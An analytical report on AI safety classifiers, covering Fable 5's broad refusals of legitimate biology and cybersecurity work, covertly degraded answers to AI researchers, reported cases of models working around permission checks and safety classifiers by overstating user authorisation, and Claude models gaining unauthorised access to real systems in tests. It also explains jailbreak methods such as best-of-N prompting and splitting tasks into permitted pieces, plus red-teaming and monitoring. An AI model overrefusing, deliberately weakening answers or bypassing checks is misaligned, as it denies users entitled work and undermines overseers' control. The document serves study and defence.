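Anthropic's researchers have published several refusal rates for their weapons classifiers, and the figures are easy to misread because they count different things.

| System | What the researchers counted | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 prototype | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 44% |
| 2025 improved version, same rules | Claude.ai traffic refused | about 1.74% |
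| 2025 improved version, chemical weapons only | Extra refusals in 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points |
| Input and output classifiers, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | Live requests refused | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Live requests refused | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Live requests refused | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Live requests flagged | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for their final system, about a third less than the 0.073% their own comparison gives for the older design. However, they present the result as a large improvement on the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, which would be a fall of almost 90%.

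Neither paper explains the gap, but several differences in method could have caused it. The 0.38-point figure comes from classifiers for chemical weapons alone and rests on about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. For the 2026 comparison, the researchers rebuilt the two-classifier design with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, used it to protect a newer model, and measured refusals in the first week of live use. They also counted requests instead of conversations, and a conversation with many requests has more chances to set off a classifier.

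The thresholds also differed, and this probably matters most. Sharma and colleagues allowed a false-positive rate of up to 5% on single WildChat questions, in addition to their 0.5-point limit on longer WildChat conversations. Cunningham and colleagues set the rebuilt system to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The older design did much better in 2026 partly because the researchers had set it to block less.

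The final system flagged more traffic than the two designs between it and the older one, but it used much less computing power, and red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities in it less often. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured the systems on different models and at different times, but all four 2026 rates are below one request in a thousand. A classifier with a narrow target, such as instructions for weapons of mass destruction, can run on general traffic with few users noticing.

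### Fable 5 at launch

Fable 5's classifiers had much broader targets, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Anthropic said at launch that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback, which means fewer than one in 20 had at least one. For the reasons above, this figure can't be compared directly with the weapons classifier's 0.05%. If a typical session had ten exchanges and the flags were independent, the rate per exchange would be up to about 0.5%.

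More seriously, the launch figure averages over people with very different experiences. Independent testers soon found that the interventions were concentrated in science and cybersecurity questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a news article published while the model was offline in June, collects their results. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions.

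Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The choice barely affected the model's score on the company's overall index, which was 75.14% with the fallback and 74.92% without it. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The classifiers must have blocked more than a third of the questions to cause a drop that large. These are exam questions, and answering them could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon.

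On Agents' Last Exam, which tests agents on extended work with checkable results, the evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks, sometimes switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the switch may not account for the whole difference.

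This is consistent with the 95% figure Anthropic gave at launch, because benchmarks contain far more graduate science than ordinary sessions do. A lawyer summarising contracts could have used Fable 5 for weeks without seeing a fallback, but the figure would have badly misled a biologist who relied on it. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

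### The hidden limits on AI development

On June 10, the day after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it would make its hidden limits on frontier AI work visible (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). A spokesperson said the company had "made the wrong tradeoff."

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for having hidden the limits, which describes how secrecy affects false alarms. According to the company, attackers can probe a safeguard they can see, so the developer has to make it robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly, with very few false positives. The spokesperson warned that, with the safeguard made visible, users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the new classifiers.

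So secrecy may well have reduced the number of false alarms, but it made each one worse, because a programmer who mistakes a deliberately poor answer for an ordinary error may spend a day trying to make it work. On the hypothetical service with 100 million exchanges a day, the 0.03% of traffic that Anthropic expected to affect would amount to 30,000 weakened answers daily. Users also could not check the claim that there were very few false positives.

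The reversal left open who should face the restriction at all. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, had called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best tools for his work. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its strongest model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the frontier from advancing. Making the limits visible does not address Howard's objection. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping this category of refusals entirely would be far better.

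### The biology rewrite

The broad block on biology lasted longer. On August 7, Anthropic announced a new classifier that had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in tests across its products. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, with advice from internal and external experts. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

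The change mostly helped people outside laboratory research. Fable 5 answered many more requests to interpret blood tests, discuss symptoms and teach school biology, and doctors and nurses could use it for more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

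If the mix of requests stayed roughly the same, the 85% cut means that about 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks before August interrupted conversations that Anthropic later allowed Fable 5 to have. The other 15 include dual-use research, any truly harmful requests and the remaining false alarms. Most of what the launch classifier blocked was therefore never its target, as Anthropic had said from the beginning.

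Anthropic's September launch post, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the improvement more narrowly, applying the 85% reduction to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine rather than to all biology-related fallbacks. The two statements would agree if nearly all the fallbacks in the August tests came from elementary questions, which is possible because many more people ask about symptoms than about viral proteins. Either way, the average is a poor guide for specialists, since a virologist might still get 20 fallbacks a week while a student's weekly total might have fallen from 20 to three.

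### Cybersecurity in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Security users waited longer for false alarms to fall, and the stricter classifier that came with Fable 5's return in July had increased them in the meantime. The first large reduction came with Fable 5.1, when Anthropic wrote that the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives than before", partly because the model could now look for vulnerabilities.

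That sentence combines two different changes. A classifier becomes more accurate when it learns to tell a debugging session from an attack, while the developer's decision to allow vulnerability searches gives it less to block and may not make it more accurate. Suppose 40 of every 100 interventions under the old rules were for vulnerability searches in source code. Permitting those searches would remove all 40, and greater accuracy would have to remove only 20 of the remaining 60 to reach the advertised total. The 40 is invented, and the real number could be quite different.

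Elsewhere in the same post, Anthropic states the figure more carefully, saying that Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average from the cyber safeguards than from the previous ones on Fable 5. If the previous safeguards are the stricter ones in force since July, some of the improvement may only have reversed the July increase. But Anthropic also says that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, so the reversal can't explain all of the improvement.

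A developer can achieve almost any reduction in interventions by permitting more, so a reduction is evidence of a better classifier only if the rules stayed the same. Programmers welcome fewer interruptions whatever the reason. Permitting more may still be right, because blocking vulnerability searches hurts defenders even when the classifier works as intended.

The safeguards still somewhat reduce Fable 5.1's performance on ordinary technical work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agentic coding, it scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. When Fable 5.1's classifiers intervened, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 completed the task, so its score includes the benefit of that fallback. Some of the five-point gap may be chance variation between runs. But the benchmark tests coding rather than hacking, and people who use the model for coding are the ones Anthropic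 least wants to interrupt.

Fable 5.1's classifiers still blocked penetration testing and exploit writing. Anthropic kept strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology in Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Organisations whose work these safeguards obstruct can apply for the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, through verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded.

### Did broad blocking allow an earlier release?

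The dates support part of Anthropic's defence that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have kept Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months. The rewritten biology filter arrived 59 days after the launch. If Anthropic had held the model back until then, people in other fields would have lost about 40 days of use, excluding the period in June when it was offline. The broad filter also did less damage than the refusal rates suggest. A biologist whose question went to Opus 4.8 on June 10 got an answer from the same model that would have answered on June 8, and so lost very little compared with no release.

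The comparison is less favourable for customers whose software received a refusal instead of a fallback. It also leaves out how customers fare relative to one another, since a security firm gains nothing from a release that speeds up every kind of programming except its own. Still, releasing Fable 5 with a broad filter was clearly better than withholding it, if those were the only options.

Anthropic probably had another option. It could have written at least the obvious exceptions before June, or delayed the launch by a few weeks to do so. Much of the August work consisted of specifying that blood tests, symptoms and schoolwork were acceptable subjects. Anthropic's researchers had known since the 2025 paper that a classifier refuses too much without a good list of permitted subjects, and they didn't need to see how Fable 5 behaved after release to include blood tests.

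There are reasonable defenses of the delay. Developers can write an exception quickly but need time to check that attackers can't exploit it, since a person planning a weapon can pose as a worried patient. Anthropic was also short of staff. In the month before launch, it moved people from other teams to double the number working on cyber safeguards, which may have left fewer for biology. Developers also learn from real traffic which harmless requests set off a classifier, so an early release may have brought the rewrite forward. To judge how much of the delay was necessary, an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests a narrower filter would have missed in June.

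The trade-off mostly burdened people who had no part in deciding it. Programmers and lawyers got a stronger model early, and Anthropic got the revenue, about a week after confidentially filing for a stock-market listing, while biologists, chemists and security workers got the interruptions. The interruptions also did Anthropic some harm. Joseph Perla, the founder of a firm that routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, in part because of the interventions. Losing customers gives a developer a reason to narrow its filters, but a weak one when the affected group is as small as virologists, all of whom a company could lose without noticing it in its accounts.

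The defence also applies only to blocks that a better classifier can remove. In June, Anthropic could tell a person whose question about a blood test was blocked that the filter was temporary, and by August it had largely kept its word. But it blocks a virologist's questions about how a pathogen spreads because the answers could help an attacker, so even a perfectly accurate classifier following the same rules would block them.

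## How classifiers fail, and how failures are measured and graded

Even with a wide safety margin, a classifier misses some harmful requests. Some of these misses are accidents, but developers worry most about people who keep trying until something gets through. They estimate how often that happens by paying outsiders to attack the safeguards. Since June 2026, several companies have been trying to agree on how to rate the severity of a successful attack.

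### Kinds of failure

A harmful request can look like ordinary work. A criminal who wants a review of a company's login code may write exactly what the company's engineer would write. Training the classifier more can't fix this, because the text doesn't show who owns the system. To stop the criminal, the AI developer has to block the engineer too or find out who is asking.

Meaning can also depend on context that the classifier lacks. Exchange classifiers solved part of this problem by processing the answer together with the prompt. But a conversation may refer to a document or an earlier discussion that only the user has. For example, a classifier can learn very little from "repeat the fourth step at a higher temperature" if it has not seen the earlier steps.

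Sometimes requests that are harmless alone are harmful in combination. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time has nothing to flag, so the developer has to rely on monitoring across requests.

Classifiers are also less reliable on subjects outside their training data. They learn from examples that developers generate from written rules, and those rules don't cover dangers the developers haven't thought of. Some gaps are deliberate. For example, Anthropic excludes fraud and scams that involve no malware from the scope of Fable 5's hacking classifiers, and uses separate classifiers for some of the subjects it excludes. Other gaps appear when people start using models in new ways. Sharma and colleagues tested a chatbot on a fixed list of questions and acknowledged that this left open how well their classifiers would work elsewhere.

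Persistent users make all of these failures more likely, because they learn from each refusal. Researchers at the networking company Cisco measured the effect on 15 proprietary models from five developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Depending on the model, attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time when the attacker had only one message, and 7.9% to 88.3% of the time when the attacker could continue the conversation. The models also ranked differently in the two tests, so a customer who compares only single-message scores may choose the wrong model.

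### How red-teaming measures robustness

In a typical red-teaming programme, a company gives outsiders access to the protected model and a list of forbidden questions. It pays them according to how many of the questions they can get the model to answer with one technique.

The company also has to decide what counts as an answer, since a model may respond with something vague or wrong. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each question, then used its answers to generate a rubric, a checklist of the details a useful answer would contain. A red-teamer's result counted as a success if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score.

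The researchers invited 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that answered all ten questions, and none of the 113 reports did. Nine reports answered more than six questions with half the detail of the unprotected model's answers. When the answers had to match that model's full detail, no report answered more than five, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

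These results may overstate the classifiers' robustness in some ways and understate it in others. The red-teamers attacked the early prototype, which was far stricter than anything a company could sell. Participants also earned their money at half detail, so they had little reason to look for a stronger attack. But some of the best-scoring reports earned points through length, and their tangential detail would have helped a real attacker much less than the scores suggest. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week, and one participant found a universal jailbreak.

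Sharma and colleagues also tested a random sample of the red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The prompts succeeded only about 16% of the time against a model with no safeguards, probably because the red-teamers had altered the questions so heavily that the model answered poorly even when it didn't refuse. Classifiers provided almost all of the protection against these attacks. Training the model to refuse reduced the success rate to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

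Developers can easily repeat a test on stored attacks whenever they change a classifier. But such tests tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, because nobody has adapted the attacks to it.

The number of questions matters because a dangerous project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrated this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is

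0.6^10 ≈ 0.006, or about 0.6%

Real steps are neither independent nor equally difficult, and an attacker can retry a question or look up the missing part in a textbook. The researchers offered the model only as an illustration, but it explains why they were willing to tolerate some successful attacks and concentrated on preventing universal ones.

### The 2026 results and their uncertainty

Cunningham and colleagues counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack got the model to answer more than five of their eight questions at half detail or better. They divided the number of serious vulnerabilities by the number of queries, because some systems had been tested much more than others. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the 95% confidence interval for each rate.

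| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rate for the final system is a little over a quarter of the rate for the oldest one, but it rests on a single event. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is m, the chance of finding none is e^(−m) and the chance of finding exactly one is m × e^(−m). The upper end of the range is the value of m at which a count of one or less would have only a 2.5% chance:

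e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 5.57

The lower end is the value at which a count of one or more would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−m) = 0.025, so m ≈ 0.025

Dividing both limits by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives 0.028 and 0.0001 per thousand queries. The true rate could be anywhere between these limits. The upper limit is about 220 times the lower one, and the range between them covers most of the range for the oldest system.

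Two ranges can overlap even when the systems differ, so a direct comparison is fairer. Red-teamers found 14 serious vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest systems combined, and the newest received 22% of the queries. If both were equally easy to break, the newest would account for at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence of an improvement.

The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are pooled. All three examine the prompt and answer together, and red-teamers found eight serious vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 queries. If these systems were no harder to break than the oldest one, a count that low would occur about 4.5% of the time. So the results are stronger evidence for examining whole exchanges than for choosing the final design over the two before it. The probe's clearest advantage is still that it takes little compute.

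Even these calculations are optimistic, because queries from the same person are not independent. In the final campaign, participants made roughly 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour, which suggests that many of them used scripts. A few skilled people may find most of the vulnerabilities, and the result could depend on whether one of them had time to take part.

The researchers also changed the campaign for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and raised the top reward to $35,000. These changes should have helped the attackers, although the new questions may have been harder. The researchers also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which could have lowered the rate per query simply by encouraging people to send more.

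The time red-teamers needed is another measure of robustness. Four attacks on the oldest system got it to answer all eight questions at half detail, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. In the final campaign, nobody got answers to all eight questions at that level, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. Outside the bounty programme, experts with automated tools have defeated deployed classifiers, but only with substantial effort.

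### Fable 5 and later tests

Before the June launch, Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty on Fable 5's hacking classifiers and reported no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Outside organisations that tested long agentic tasks had not found one either, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. One partner sent Fable 5 harmful single-message requests, alone and combined with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them.

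A 1,000-hour test that finds no universal jailbreaks can't rule out an average rate of about three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. At that rate, a test of that length would still find none about 5% of the time, since e^(−3) ≈ 0.05. Ten people working full-time would put in 333 hours in about a week.

How much an hour of testing reveals also depends on the tester's skill. A few specialists at the Institute made progress in a short test, while bounty hunters spent 1,000 hours without a full success. The total hours spent on a bounty are therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier resists attackers more skilled than the participants.

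According to Anthropic, nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by June 30. A month later, the research organisation FAR.AI published an independent test, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimated what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attacks, while Grok 4.5, from Elon Musk's xAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. Unlike a count of successful attacks, a cost estimate can be compared with what a criminal stands to gain. However, a different team might still jailbreak a model that resisted the attacks in this test.

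By December, the leading models had changed, and so had the measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by a security startup, gives the chance that a model's safeguards against chemical misuse will break within one attempt. The figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Both sound low, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one break in 50 attempts would be

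1 − (1 − 0.014)^50 ≈ 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra

1 − (1 − 0.057)^50 ≈ 95% for Gemini 4 Neon

One person's attempts are not independent, since someone who fails 20 times may lack the skill to succeed. The success rate per attempt is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do, and a jailbreak that works on one question is far from a universal one.

These figures mean little without a figure for false alarms, because a model that refuses everything can't be jailbroken. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) therefore counts the refusal of a legitimate request as a failure too. It also recommends scoring the request and the answer separately. An alarming question that gets a useless answer is a less serious finding than a mild question that gets a working attack. On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced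 an index that rates models on both refusing harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, and answering harmless ones.

### Whether a jailbreak weakens the answers

A jailbreak can get past the safeguards and still leave the attacker with poor answers, because the model has to interpret a complicated disguise while it works on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions with four possible answers each. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one jailbreak and 49% under another. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first jailbreak removed most of the model's advantage over chance.

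Newer models lose less capability when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found average losses of 33.1% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. They advised developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. Minor jailbreaks reach only the safety margin, narrow harmful ones unlock a single dangerous task, such as writing a particular exploit, and universal ones unlock a whole class of dangerous tasks.

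People can easily disagree about how to apply these categories. The US government imposed its June export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic called the bypass narrow at most, and neither side could point to an agreed standard. The severity was still in dispute two weeks later, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026).

When Anthropic restored the model, it proposed the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, traces the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to rate flaws in ordinary software.

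Reviewers score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that are already available. The top score of 4 is for output at an expert's level, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused. A score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
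- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that is already public gets full marks. One that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted person reported in confidence, scores zero.

The total gives a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. This restriction makes sense because the developer may be grading its own product. Reviewers might raise the level if the jailbreak has revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the technique is more dangerous when combined with another.

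In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a way to make a public model locate one type of flaw in hospital booking systems. No other tool can find these flaws, and the model's reports are as good as a specialist's, so capability gain scores 4. The technique works on many booking systems but only for that one type of flaw, so breadth scores low. Ease of weaponization also scores low because the technique takes dozens of careful retries by someone experienced with language models. The researcher tells only the developer, so discoverability scores 0. The total is well below the maximum, although reviewers could raise the level if the flaws would let an attacker shut down hospitals.

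If the researcher then posts the technique online, its discoverability score rises to the maximum, which raises the total. Suppose that a year later a free scanner can find the same flaws. Capability gain then drops to zero, which ends the assessment, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 even though the model behaves exactly as before. Anthropic illustrates the same effect with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw was still unknown, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

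The moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to repair first, but it could let ratings fall across the industry while the danger to hospitals grows. If one company sells a strong model with weak safeguards, that model adds to what attackers can already do, so jailbreaks of everyone else's models score lower.

Discoverability is hard to score for a different reason. A developer knows that a researcher reported a technique in confidence but can't know whether a criminal found it first. A score of zero may therefore reflect the developer's lack of knowledge more than how hard the technique is to find.

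The scale also depends on people reporting what they find. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 lets anyone submit a hacking jailbreak without a confidentiality agreement and tell other affected companies about it, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. But the programme pays nothing and doesn't cover weapons. Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

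Anthropic called its draft an early version and asked for criticism. On November 10, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. The forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its criteria closely resemble Anthropic's, but the rating is still a proposal.

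### Slow and costly enough to detect

Anthropic wrote in June that completely preventing universal jailbreaks of its classifiers is probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

The search for a jailbreak is probably easy to notice. To separate real red-teamers from people using the programme's free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. Their final system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a hundredth of that rate. Someone who learns by trial and error gets many refusals, but so does a virologist with legitimate questions, and a developer can't ban everyone who triggers the classifiers often.

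It is less clear that the cost would deter anyone. At an assumed $100 an hour, the 30 hours spent on the one serious vulnerability in the final system would be worth $3,000, and the 1,736 hours spent by all participants about $174,000. An attacker's actual cost would depend on skill and luck, but a successful ransomware gang or any government could afford either sum.

Most of this burden also falls only on the first attacker. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, others can buy or copy it and use it without leaving a trail of failed attempts. The developer then has to notice the successful attacks themselves, which the classifiers have by definition missed.

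How quickly the developer has to react depends on the harm. A gang that uses a model to break into companies needs it for weeks, so a developer who cuts off the gang's access on the third day prevents most of the damage. Somebody who wants instructions for a weapon needs each answer only once. A long weapons project takes many questions, which gives the developer some time, but closing the account doesn't take back the answers already given.

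Attackers can also use another model. Oathout and colleagues sent 1,849 hacking prompts to a range of models. The leading open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers, gave a prohibited answer 44% of the time. Every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time, and the best two less than 1%. Strong safeguards on Fable 5 therefore protect only against misuse that less guarded models aren't capable of assisting. This is a good reason to apply safeguards to the most capable models first, but the protection lasts only until a less guarded model catches up.

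Anthropic's argument is therefore more convincing for hacking than for weapons, and in both cases it depends on somebody noticing the attack in time. Red-teaming programmes don't normally test whether anybody would. Their participants are allowed to continue after hundreds of refusals, so the results measure how long an attack takes when nobody closes the attacker's account.

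## Monitoring use around the clock, across requests and accounts

A developer needs stored records to notice an attack that its classifiers have missed, so that it can compare requests made days apart or from different accounts. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists this offline monitoring separately from threat intelligence, in which investigators study real cases of misuse.

### An invented case, from request to enforcement

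Suppose a gang plans to steal patient records from a chain of dental clinics and demand money for them. It opens three accounts with a model provider, each with its own email address and payment card. The gang uses the first account to ask for a list of the clinics' public login pages, the second to ask for a script that tries each name and password in a spreadsheet, and the third, a few days later, to ask for a program that compresses a large database and copies it to cloud storage. The classifier lets all three requests through.

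The provider stores each exchange with the account's details. An automated system then searches the records from a rolling window, such as the last 30 days, for anything that connects them. Here the clinics' name appears in all three accounts, and all three sessions begin with the same paragraph of instructions. Real investigators rely on similar clues. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes propagandists who reused instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. In one case, shared web hosting helped Anthropic connect about 70 supposedly independent news sites to a single account.

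Linking requests helps because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one customer in 100,000 is preparing a break-in, and each of the three requests is 20 times as likely to come from such a person as from anyone else. The odds that the customer is an attacker are then

after one request: 20 / 100,000, or 1 in 5,000

after three requests: 20 × 20 × 20 / 100,000 = 0.08, a probability of about 7%

If the shared instructions are also 20 times as likely to come from an attacker, the odds rise to 1.6 to 1, a probability of about 62%.

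This calculation treats the clues as independent, which they aren't. For example, the clinics' own IT contractor might make all three requests in one week. The most useful clues are therefore ones that honest customers rarely produce, such as an effort to make one customer look like three.

Next, a more capable model or a person reads the linked exchanges and looks for an innocent explanation. If the evidence is weak, the provider may send only a warning. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on the level of violations across the whole account, not on single requests. If the evidence is strong, the provider closes all three accounts and adds the pattern to its automated searches in case the gang returns. If the gang had used an account stolen from an honest business, closing it would punish the victim, and the provider would do better to warn the owner and block the gang.

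### Misuse that a single exchange doesn't reveal

Some attackers look for a jailbreak by brute force. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work. A classifier might block 299 variations and miss the 300th. An analyst can see 300 near-copies of the same question in the stored records, whereas a virologist may get as many refusals on many different questions.

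Other attackers divide a forbidden task into permitted pieces. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to test Fable 5.1, and its testers spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for publicly documented flaws. The classifiers blocked requests that stated this goal, so in ten sessions the testers hid it and asked for fixes, worked examples and small utilities, which the rules allow. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps. Monitoring could have linked the harmless-looking requests sent to Fable 5.1 with one another, but it would have had no record of the second model's work. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as much without Fable 5.1's help.

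An API key is the secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider, so a request made with a stolen key can look just like one from its owner. A change in how the key is used may be the only sign of the theft. For example, a key that a retailer normally uses to answer shoppers' questions might start being used at night to scan foreign servers. Anthropic writes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that such thefts are difficult to detect unless it can monitor traffic for abnormal behaviour.

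Long campaigns give investigators more evidence. Anthropic investigated a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organisations. Their AI agents saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions so that each session could pick up where the last one stopped. An analyst who compares such sessions can see the list of stolen passwords grow, which is hard to explain as legitimate coursework.

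An agent can also do harm that its user never requested. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Deleting a folder may be part of the job or a serious violation, depending on an instruction given twenty steps earlier. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model had broken permission checks or worked around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

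Stored records are useful only if somebody searches them for the right thing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests. The company found the incidents in its own transcripts, but it began searching only after OpenAI disclosed a similar break-in on July 21.

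### Detections in the companies' threat reports

Anthropic and OpenAI publish some of their investigations in threat reports, which can't include campaigns the companies missed. Anthropic also warns that it picks the most notable cases, so readers can't treat them as typical.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes one of the first cases of largely automated hacking. In mid-September 2025, the company detected an operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to automate large parts of its attacks on government agencies, technology firms, banks and chemical manufacturers. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the group breached a small number of these targets. Anthropic stopped the campaign, but only after those breaches had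 occurred.

A smaller operation in the spring of 2026 did more visible damage. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, running the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys. The activist had written a tool that searched public software packages for exposed keys, checked which ones worked and switched between them, so the traffic blended in with the key owners' own. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had got inside at least 14. By then the attacker had copied an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party members and donors, and had built a dark-web search engine for looking up people connected with the targeted movement. Anthropic disrupted the activity but doesn't say what first alerted it or how far into the month that happened.

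In a third case, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce daily pro-Russian material for a local radio station, and contracts that required its staff to be loyal to the country's president and to Russia. Anthropic's monitoring had apparently not identified the operation before a tip came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Listeners were already hearing the broadcasts by then. After the tip, Anthropic began a review, removed the account and built automated detection for similar operations.

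Anthropic had more success with the 70 fake news sites, which it traced to a French advertising agency. It calls this an early disruption because the sites had attracted few real readers, although the agency had already published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

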